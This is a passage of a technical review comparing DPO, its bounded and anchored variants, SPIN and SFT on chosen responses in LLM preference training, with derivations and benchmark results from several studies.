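*Rethinking DPO* bounds the rejected term instead. Its Bounded DPO replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. With equal shares, this mixture can't fall below half the reference model's value, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the lead in log-probability. Everything beyond that has to come from the chosen response. The paper trained Qwen2.5 models with four losses:

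| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO had the best score in each column, but each score comes from one run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so its sampling error is almost two points, and the 1.6-point advantage over DPO at 7B could be due to chance.

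*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push against improbable rejected responses. On the Pythia model, this turned the chosen responses' loss of 11.9 units into a gain of 1.2 or 1.3 and cut the loss for unrelated responses from 27.6 to between 1.4 and 3.9. Judge models preferred the results of gated training in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. *ACPO* (2026), tested on models that handle images and text, also weakens the rejected term. It keeps the chosen response's implicit reward steady, while under DPO that reward declines.

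*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes changes only for responses in the data. The penalty for a response whose probability has changed by a factor t is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. So if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the responses in the data end up with at most 37% of their original probability. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest when the probability hasn't changed.

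They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. SquaredPO reduced displacement, but after one pass it scored 29.2 on LC-AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 29.6, and the two were level on MT-Bench. The difference appeared with longer training. After four passes, the DPO model's summaries beat the original model's only 34.7% of the time, while SquaredPO's win rate was 51.0%. So some displacement seems to cost little in a short run, and preventing it mainly protects against overtraining. (Even SquaredPO's 51.0% is hardly an improvement on the original model.)

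### Is the chosen response a target or an anchor?

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tried this with Llama-2-70B-Chat. For each problem, the model wrote 20 or 30 solutions, and they paired those that reached the correct answer with those that didn't. These are accuracies after one round:

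| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The combined loss performed best on all three. This may be because the chosen responses contain correct reasoning and the SFT term makes the model learn more of it. Or the SFT term may only keep the policy from drifting to text outside the data, while the model learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

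The results for SFT alone show that the model could learn something by imitating the chosen solutions. But if imitation were the combined loss's whole benefit, SFT followed by DPO should have captured most of it, and that sequence did worse than DPO alone on GSM8K and MATH. The SFT term therefore has to act during the contrast, which suggests that it serves as an anchor. Nearly all the chosen solutions also came from the model itself, so they contained little that was new to it. On MATH, though, the combined loss beat SFT by only 0.9 points, so imitation could account for most of the gain there.

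SFT alone has the opposite problem to displacement. Pang and colleagues found that SFT on only the chosen solutions raised the rejected solutions' log-probabilities almost as much as the chosen ones'. Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem share most of their features, so imitating the correct ones barely separates the two.

*Rethinking DPO* argues that the SFT term overwhelms DPO. With a weight of 1 on the SFT term and a beta of 0.1, the SFT term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. But Pang and colleagues divide the SFT loss by the response's length, so for a 200-token solution the SFT push is 0.005, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start of training. The SFT push becomes the larger of the two only once the policy separates the chosen and rejected responses well, and by then it mostly keeps the chosen response's probability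 steady.

DPO-Positive offers a cleaner comparison because its penalty is designed as an anchor and stops once the chosen response is back at its starting probability, while an SFT term keeps pushing that probability up. In the Qwen tests above, DPO-Positive did better than the SFT term on both benchmarks at 0.5B and worse at 7B, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Whether preference training learns from the chosen response or from the contrast with the rejected one may also depend on the pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* uses difficult pairs for SFT instead of DPO and reports better results than adding an SFT term for every pair. When the contrast is unreliable, the chosen response may still be a useful target.

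### Training on rejected responses alone

If the chosen response is only an anchor, something else should be able to replace it. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the language experiment, Gemma 2B generated four responses to each prompt, and the two with the lowest reward model scores counted as rejected.

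The model improved from rejected responses alone, but only with a strong enough KL penalty. Training on accepted responses alone was stable with or without the penalty. Training on both was faster than training on either alone. So learning from rejected responses requires some constraint on the model, but a KL penalty can provide it without any good responses.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a larger effect in a robot-stacking task, using a dataset they say they constructed to make the effect strong. Imitating all the recorded attempts earned a reward of 24, and training only on the accepted actions earned 27. Imitating all the attempts while also training against the rejected actions earned 77, and combining all three methods earned 93.

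Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and penalized wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones. This made two Qwen models more likely to solve a problem at every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat standard methods that use both rewards and penalties. Rewarding only correct solutions improved the first attempt but made the models less likely to find a correct answer when given many attempts, because their solutions became less varied.

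A model can therefore improve without a good response to copy, at least when it can already produce better ones. Making its errors less likely leaves more probability for its other responses. Both language experiments used the model's own samples, so they don't show that chosen responses are unnecessary in an ordinary DPO dataset written by other models. The model being trained may almost never write the rejected responses in such a dataset, in which case making them less likely frees almost no probability.

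The content of the rejected responses also matters. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during one critical phase of training, an extra negative example could raise accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one, and that plausible near misses worked best. But near misses also contain a lot of good material. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. The model improved substantially and finished only 5% to 10% behind one trained on correct solutions. A loss that lowers the probability of such a solution as a whole also lowers the probability of its sound steps, which a correct solution may share.

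## When does DPO do no better than fine-tuning on the chosen responses?

DPO does no better than SFT when imitating the chosen responses is enough to teach the model most of what the benchmark rewards. That is most likely when the chosen responses are much better than the model's own and the model hasn't trained on them before. Pan and colleagues prove that one form of DPO is approximately the same as SFT on the chosen responses, but their assumptions exclude ordinary DPO, in which the rejected responses never change. In the same paper, ordinary DPO clearly beat SFT on three of five benchmarks.

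### Why the rejected responses cancel out

The theorem applies to preference pairs built without a judge. The chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model, and the policy generates new rejected responses throughout training. Pan and colleagues call this setup online DPO.

In the DPO gradient, each pair has a weight σ(z), where z is the implicit reward of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. At the start of training z is zero, and for small z the function is almost a straight line:

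$$\sigma(z)\approx\frac12+\frac z4$$

The constant ½ contributes the following to the gradient, where π_c is the distribution of the chosen responses and the prompt is left out for brevity:

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\Big)$$

The first average is the one that SFT uses. The second is always zero:

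$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

If a model has a separate score for each answer and gives one answer 30% of the time, slightly raising that answer's score increases its log-probability at a rate of 0.7 and lowers that of every other answer at a rate of 0.3. The average rate of change over the model's own answers is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

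So at this level of approximation, pushing down the policy's own responses has no effect on average. SFT can make the chosen responses more likely only by taking probability from what the model currently writes, so labelling samples of that writing as rejected adds no new direction to the average update.

The other part of the weight, z/4, multiplies out into four products. One averages to zero for the same reason as before. Another, the rejected response's implicit reward times its own gradient, averages to β times the gradient of a KL divergence, and so becomes a penalty for leaving the reference model. The remaining two adjust how strongly training raises each chosen response. Writing r̄ for the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, the total is

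$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\Big[\Big(\frac12+\frac{\bar r-\hat r_\theta(y)}{4}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Pan and colleagues treat the adjustment next to the ½ as a small error. Dropping it leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

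At a beta of 0.1, the penalty has a weight of only 0.05, so this is SFT with a light restraint. (The factor β/2 in front hardly matters, because the AdamW optimizer used in these experiments rescales gradients by their typical size.)

They also expect the dropped adjustment to be positive, which would strengthen the SFT part, but early in training it is negative on average. This is because the first steps raise the implicit rewards of the chosen responses, while the average over the policy's own responses stays close to zero. The argument still holds, because the adjustment is small as long as the implicit rewards are small.

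### What the proof needs

The straight line is accurate only while the two implicit rewards are close. At z = −1, the true weight is 0.27 and the line gives 0.25. At z = −2, the true weight is 0.12 and the line gives 0. At z = −4, the true weight is 0.02 but the line gives −0.5, which would lower the probability of the chosen response.

With beta at 0.1, z reaches −2 once the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 20 relative to the rejected one's. For two responses of 400 tokens, that is an average relative gain of 0.05 per token, which a long training run can easily exceed. Beyond that point DPO nearly stops training on the pair, while SFT continues to train on the chosen response. A small beta doesn't prevent this by itself, because it also lets the policy move further from the reference model.

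The cancellation also requires unselected samples from the *current* policy. If the rejected responses are old samples from the reference model, they cancel only at the first step. After that, DPO pushes the policy away from its earlier responses, which SFT does not do. Selecting the best of several samples breaks the cancellation from the start. Pan and colleagues selected samples this way when they mixed on-policy responses into their data, so the theorem doesn't cover that experiment.

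The earlier example with three answers, where the reference model gives the good one a probability of 0.50, shows how much the difference can matter at a beta of 0.1. The table shows the good answer's probability once training has converged, for two pools of chosen responses:

| Good, medium and bad answers among the chosen | SFT | DPO, rejected responses fixed | DPO, rejected responses always new |
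|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 0.32 |

Fixed samples from the reference model lead to the overshoot described earlier. If the policy keeps replacing them with its own samples, training settles near the SFT result, but slightly closer to the reference model. So the theorem describes a version of DPO without the overshoot.

Even under ideal conditions, the rejected responses cancel out only on average, so in a batch of 32 pairs they still add noise that SFT doesn't have.

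### Pan and colleagues' own test

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on their usual 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. One run continued SFT on the best response to each prompt. Another used the same responses as the chosen ones in online DPO. The table adds their ordinary DPO run with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected:

| Prompts | Training | LC-AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
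|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Ordinary DPO | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Continued SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
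| Open Assistant 2 | Ordinary DPO | 20.9 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 48.4 | 78.4 |

Online DPO and SFT scored nearly the same, as the theorem predicts. Online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points, which is about the sampling error of LC-AlpacaEval 2. This small, consistent lead could come from DPO keeping the model close to the reference model, or from whatever contrast the approximation leaves out. Similar scores are what one would expect if the two methods trained the model in the same way, but they don't prove that they did.

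On the chat benchmark, DPO did little or no better than SFT on the chosen responses. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses gained 23.1 points, and ordinary DPO gained 23.8 with the worst responses as the rejected ones. With any of the other three sets of rejected responses, ordinary DPO scored lower than SFT.

On the other benchmarks, ordinary DPO did beat SFT, by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. These leads don't depend on using the worst responses, since all four ordinary DPO runs with the best chosen responses beat SFT on all three benchmarks. The MMLU lead is the most reliable, because that test has about 14,000 questions and a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points. It also appears with the Open Assistant 2 prompts, where SFT and online DPO both lowered the MMLU score and ordinary DPO slightly raised it.

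This restricts the claim of equivalence to online DPO. Pan and colleagues use the result to argue that contrast may not be essential in general, but developers usually run DPO with fixed rejected responses, and here the model seems to have learned or kept something from those responses that it didn't get from imitation. The reference model is unlikely to explain the benefit, because online DPO also had one and didn't get the benefit.

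The comparison may be unfair to SFT, because its peak learning rate was twice DPO's and Pan and colleagues report no search over learning rates for either method. With a lower rate, SFT might have kept more of the starting model's knowledge. They also don't say how often the policy generated new rejected responses, so it is unclear how closely the experiment matched the theorem.

### New responses from a strong teacher

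In an older study, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about chat benchmarks, without the theory. At the time, developers of open models often ran SFT on responses from GPT-3.5 and then DPO with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO stage brought large gains, but it also introduced a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested what happened when GPT-4 wrote the SFT responses instead.

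The comparison used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with a chatbot. The two-stage models were first trained with SFT on a teacher's responses to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, a judge compared a response from the same teacher with one from the fine-tuned model, which was then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. The one-stage models were trained with SFT on the teacher's responses to all the prompts.

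With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO raised most base models' AlpacaEval win rates by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's responses. But SFT alone on GPT-4's responses matched or beat this for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, DPO added little or nothing to SFT. A smaller test with Claude in both roles and Llama 7B as the base model gave the same result.

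That last set-up resembles the theorem's in that the chosen responses came mostly from a strong teacher and the rejected ones mostly from the initial model. The match wasn't exact, because the judge could rate the initial model's response higher, and DPO then trained against the teacher's. But the same judge also evaluated the final models, which should have helped DPO.

Sharma and colleagues also swapped the preference data of two models whose teacher was GPT-3.5. Llama 7B scored 45.0 when trained on pairs containing its own responses and 47.6 when trained on pairs containing Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B scored 71.1 with its own and 68.5 with Llama's. The standard errors were 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the scores depended much more on which model was trained than on which model wrote the student responses.

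Their explanation is that a weak student rarely writes anything worth reinforcing. They illustrate it with a simulated choice among 100 actions, in which the teacher's typical action ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher yields more reward than preference training on pairs of the student's actions. The explanation holds in the simulation, but it doesn't explain the main experiment, where every pair included a teacher response that DPO could learn from.

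A simpler explanation is that GPT-4's typical response was already close to what GPT-4 prefers as a judge, so fine-tuning on those responses left little for preference training to add. If so, the result would apply only to feedback from models, as Sharma and colleagues caution. People may prefer long, detailed answers when they compare two responses but not bother to write them, so the responses people write can be worse than the ones they would choose.

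### Responses that the model has already imitated

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, comes even closer to the theorem's set-up but gives the opposite result. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced it for developers who have only an SFT dataset. Each round has two steps:

1. The current model writes a response to every prompt in the dataset.
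2. Training with the DPO loss treats the dataset's response as chosen and the model's as rejected, with the current model as the reference model.

The new model then generates the rejected responses for the next round, so they are on-policy when the round starts and gradually become off-policy as the model trains.

They began with a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through SFT on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a larger collection written by OpenAI models. They compared SPIN on 50,000 of those prompts with another pass of SFT over all 200,000 conversations:

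| Training | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| Another pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, first round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, fourth round | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

SPIN gained 2.66 points in its first round, while more SFT on the same source lost 0.91. The two runs processed roughly the same number of responses, since SPIN's two passes over 50,000 pairs covered 200,000 responses. Chen and colleagues don't give the learning rate for the extra SFT, and the three-point drop on MMLU after it suggests that the rate may have been too high. But even if the extra SFT had left the score unchanged, it would have been well behind SPIN.

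The result probably differs because this model had already been trained on the chosen responses. One pass of SFT had taught it most of what it could learn by imitation, but its own responses were still visibly worse than the dataset's. For example, it answered a question about commuting in Southampton with invented percentages for cars, buses and bicycles, while the dataset's answer acknowledges having no current data. After the first round of SPIN, the model's answer no longer included invented figures. SFT raises the probability of the honest answer but involves no check on whether the model still produces the invented one, whereas SPIN targets the model's mistakes by training on its own samples.

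This doesn't refute the theorem. At the first step of a round, the SPIN gradient points in the same direction as the SFT gradient on the same prompts. The two directions can differ afterwards, because the rejected responses stay fixed for the whole round while the policy moves away from them.

The mathematics of SPIN gives the same picture. With λ in the role of beta, the ideal result of one round is

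$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

which is the DPO optimum with the current model as both the reference model and the source of rejected responses. Chen and colleagues prove that the process can rest once the model matches the chosen distribution, and they conclude that it converges there.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion for the λ of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used in most rounds. Taking logarithms shows that each round multiplies the log-ratio between the model and the chosen distribution by 1 − 1/λ, apart from a constant. With λ at 0.1, that factor is −9, so every completed round would overshoot by more than the last. In the three-answer example with the better chosen pool, the first round gives the good answer a probability of 0.91, and the second would give almost all the probability to the bad one. Real rounds stop long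 before the optimum, which is probably why SPIN works. For the last round, Chen and colleagues raised λ to 5, which makes the factor 0.8 and the process stable.

They accept that the chosen responses set a ceiling for SPIN, as Pan and colleagues do for DPO. But that doesn't make SPIN equivalent to SFT. Here the model was still well below the ceiling, and SFT had stopped bringing it closer.

### When good responses are unlikely to begin with

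When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, their baselines included a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses (SFT). In their dialogue experiment, DPO started from that same model, so it had both stages of training. A win for DPO in this set-up shows that contrast with rejected responses can improve a model after SFT, but it doesn't rule out that the same amount of further SFT would also have improved it.

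*Zephyr* (2023) started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared another pass of SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback responses with one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback. The DPO model did much better on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. But DPO couldn't replace the first SFT stage. Without that stage, the model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for the final model, which had SFT and then three passes of DPO.

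In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to work out when DPO does better than SFT on the chosen responses. They gave a language model artificial goals about length, which let them measure success exactly. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the starting model would almost never write the ideal response. DPO did far better on this task. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, 203, which the starting model already produced often, and the two methods did about equally well.

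They also tested a third case, in which short responses were again best but 95% of the training data came from a distribution of much shorter responses than the model's own. Having so many examples of the ideal behaviour should have helped imitation, but DPO still moved the model much further towards that behaviour than imitation did.

Their explanation is that SFT trains the model to cover all the chosen data. The loss is large on any chosen response to which the model assigns low probability, so the model spreads probability over good and mediocre chosen responses alike. Contrast with rejected responses lets it concentrate on some of the chosen ones, as the DPO optimum does. Tajwar and colleagues prove a related result, but only that there always exists a dataset on which pushing down rejected responses widens the probability gap between chosen and rejected responses. This doesn't imply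 that a typical dataset has this property.

A simulation gives more direct evidence that contrast matters. It started with a method that only imitates the best of several sampled responses, then added a term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred ones. This closed the gap with IPO, a close relative of DPO. The added term didn't introduce a reference model, so the improvement must have come from lowering the probability of the dispreferred responses.

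On real preference data, DPO again beat SFT on the chosen responses. One test started with a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 responses and used UltraFeedback pairs with responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DPO won even though many of the chosen responses came from GPT-4, a stronger model than the GPT-3.5 that the policy had imitated. This is hard to reconcile with Sharma and colleagues' result. One difference is that their SFT data came from a single strong teacher, whereas the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from a mixture of models, and SFT copies the whole mixture.

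A more recent comparison on UltraFeedback is even more lopsided, but it is weak evidence about imitation. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval win rates with and without the length correction were 9.4% and 16.8% after DPO, but 0.3% and 1.7% after SFT on the chosen responses. Llama-3-8B's were 5.1% and 4.7% after DPO, and 2.9% and 2.6% after SFT. The paper's explanation is that UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poor material for SFT. But Pan and colleagues nearly tripled their model's score with SFT on the best responses to UltraFeedback prompts, so a bad training run more likely explains why Mistral's SFT win rates were below 2%.

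### SFT and DPO as one family

Some theoretical work treats the two methods as versions of a single one, without requiring the rejected responses to come from the policy. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from the goal of matching the distribution of a set of demonstrations while staying close to a reference model. They rewrite this as a search for a reward function together with the best policy for it. For the best policy, the reward of a response is its implicit reward plus a constant, just as in DPO. With one particular measure of the distance between distributions, the goal then becomes

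$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\beta\log\pi(y)-\text{terms that do not depend on }\pi\big]$$

which is SFT. They conclude that SFT also learns an implicit reward and is a special case of the same framework.

This is true, but any training method learns an implicit reward in this sense, because every policy is the best one for the reward β log(π/π_ref) under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. SFT and DPO differ in which reward they learn. Wang and colleagues themselves describe SFT as moving in the average direction of the demonstrations, and DPO as moving in the direction from the rejected to the chosen response. The shared framework therefore doesn't predict that the two will give equally good models.

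*Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* (2025) offers another unification, this one for models that control robots. It derives both SFT and a form of reinforcement learning from one preference-learning objective. To derive SFT, it assumes that the probability of an expert's preference for a demonstration is proportional to the policy's probability of producing it. That assumption is close to a definition of SFT, so this result doesn't settle the empirical question either.

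In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the reference model has no effect on the SFT gradient because it appears only in terms that don't depend on the policy. Nothing in SFT therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model, so they suggest using a lower learning rate to limit how far the policy moves. The usual rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, which is 40 times lower. In their experiments, which ran SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback, lowering the SFT learning rate raised the final win rate by as much as six points, from 15.6% to 21.5%.

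They didn't compare SFT with DPO on the same responses, but their result means a comparison at the usual learning rates could favour DPO for reasons unrelated to the rejected responses. Pan and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for SFT, only twice their rate for DPO, which may partly explain why SFT did so well on their chat benchmark.

### Conditions for a draw

How fair the comparisons were varies a good deal:

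| Study | Did both methods get the same good responses? | Settings tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, online DPO | Yes | No search reported | About equal |
| Sharma and colleagues, same teacher | Mostly; the judge could reject the teacher's response | 3 learning rates for SFT, 1 for DPO | Equal, or SFT ahead |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT had 200,000, SPIN 50,000 of them | No search reported | SPIN ahead |
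| Tajwar and colleagues | Yes | 4 learning rates for SFT; 5 for DPO, with 4 values of beta | DPO ahead, except where good responses were already common |

In the two studies that searched over settings, the method with more settings to choose from did better. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Tajwar and colleagues' two methods did equally well on one task under the same search, but it could explain part of the disagreement over GPT-4's responses. None of these comparisons exactly equalized computation. DPO trains on two responses per example instead of one and needs the reference model's probabilities, and on-policy methods have to generate the rejected responses first.

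With those reservations, SFT seems to match DPO only if the model can still improve by imitating the chosen responses. This is true of new responses from a strong teacher but mostly not of responses from an earlier SFT stage. The typical chosen response must also be close to what the evaluator favors, since SFT can't pick out the best part of a mixture. SFT also needs a learning rate low enough to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

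The source of the rejected responses also matters. If they are always fresh samples from the policy and the implicit rewards stay small, the two methods should perform equally well whatever the quality of the chosen responses, so poor chosen responses would make the model worse under both. If the rejected responses are fixed, as in most DPO datasets, the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The methods can still perform equally well, but Pan and colleagues found this only on the chat and arithmetic benchmarks. None of these studies varied both the novelty of the chosen responses and the freshness of the rejected ones, so it is hard to know which explains more of the difference between SPIN and the other results.

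## Can a model improve from chosen responses no better than its own?

Geng and colleagues trained several models with DPO on pairs whose chosen responses came from models of similar or lower ability, and the trained models improved. SFT on the same kind of chosen responses made models worse, so imitation can't explain the gains. But the gains were much smaller on skills where the model that wrote the chosen responses was actually weaker than the model being trained.

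### The delta learning hypothesis

They call their idea the delta learning hypothesis. Let μ(x, y) be the utility of response y to prompt x, which can stand for human preference or for anything else a developer wants to increase. For a model M, the hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs with μ(x, y_c) > μ(x, y_r) that meet two conditions:

1. The utility of the chosen response is no higher than what M can already achieve, so SFT on it hurts M or at best doesn't help.
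2. Preference training on the pair improves M beyond μ(x, y_c).

A few successful datasets are enough to show that some preference pairs can improve a model even when the chosen responses are no better than its own, and a failure on another dataset would not refute this. For a developer, it matters more how common such pairs are and how much they help.

Geng and colleagues cite earlier work from 2024 in which Yao and colleagues improved models on some tasks by training them on pairs of wrong answers, one less wrong than the other.

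### Three small tests

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback. They removed all responses from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left Vicuna-33B as the best generator. They then trained two Llama models on what remained. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

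| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the 8B model's LC-AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.9 to 8.9 and its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO raised the same scores to 26.3 and 81.1, and IFEval accounts for more than half of its average gain. The data did include some strong supervision, because GPT-4 had judged which of the weak responses was better.

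The next test was the one with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote responses with an exact number of bold sections, and Geng and colleagues trained the same model on them:

| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
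| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training a model to imitate responses with three sections lowered the number of sections it wrote. Training it with DPO to prefer those responses over ones with two sections raised the number. Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect. This is clear evidence that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses can determine which way training changes a model.

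It is less clear that the model "improved". In the example Geng and colleagues print, the trained model puts almost every word in bold. Utility as they defined it rose, but the response became unreadable. The model learned from the pairs that more bold is better, but nothing in them showed when to stop. Oddly, SFT on responses with nine sections also overshot, to an average of 24.6, so a few extreme responses may be inflating the averages.

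The last of the small tests used the model's own responses as the chosen ones, so they were no better than what it already writes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always picking the most likely next token, and a 3B model from the same family supplied the rejected responses. DPO on these pairs raised the average across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. DPO on the original pairs improved seven of the eight scores but lowered the one on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, by 1.3 points.

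### Replacing Tülu 3's strong responses with weak ones

A gain of 0.4 points has little practical use, so Geng and colleagues also tried the idea at full scale. They compared it with the preference recipe for Tülu 3, which starts from 271,000 prompts. A pool of models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, responds to them, and GPT-4o scores the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response is used as the chosen one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. The GPT-4o scoring alone costs about $10,000.

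They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but removed the judge and all the large models. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. With a 3B model as the chosen generator, producing the data took about 6% of the original computation. The averages cover eleven benchmarks:

| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
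|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Several much stronger models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak dataset gave a score of 63.4, which is 0.4 higher than training on the strong one. That score was the best of five random seeds, so the lead means little. But Tülu 3's developers also picked the best of several seeds, so calling the result a tie seems fair.

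The averages hide a large difference between benchmarks. On MATH, for instance, where the 3B Qwen model scored twice as high as Tülu, its responses were not weak at all. The next table sorts the benchmarks by whether the chosen generator scored below or above the starting model, and gives Tülu's average gain on each group:

| Preference data | Gain where the generator was weaker | Gain where it was stronger |
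|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 1.7 (9 benchmarks) | 8.7 (1 benchmark) |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 1.3 (7 benchmarks) | 8.4 (4 benchmarks) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 2.6 (4 benchmarks) | 8.1 (7 benchmarks) |

(The 1.5B Qwen model tied with Tülu on one coding benchmark, which the table leaves out.)

The main evidence for the hypothesis is in the middle column. The 1.5B Qwen model was 11.4 points worse than Tülu on average, yet its responses helped Tülu improve on eight of the nine benchmarks where Qwen scored lower. On GSM8K, for example, Tülu rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although Qwen scored only 66.2.

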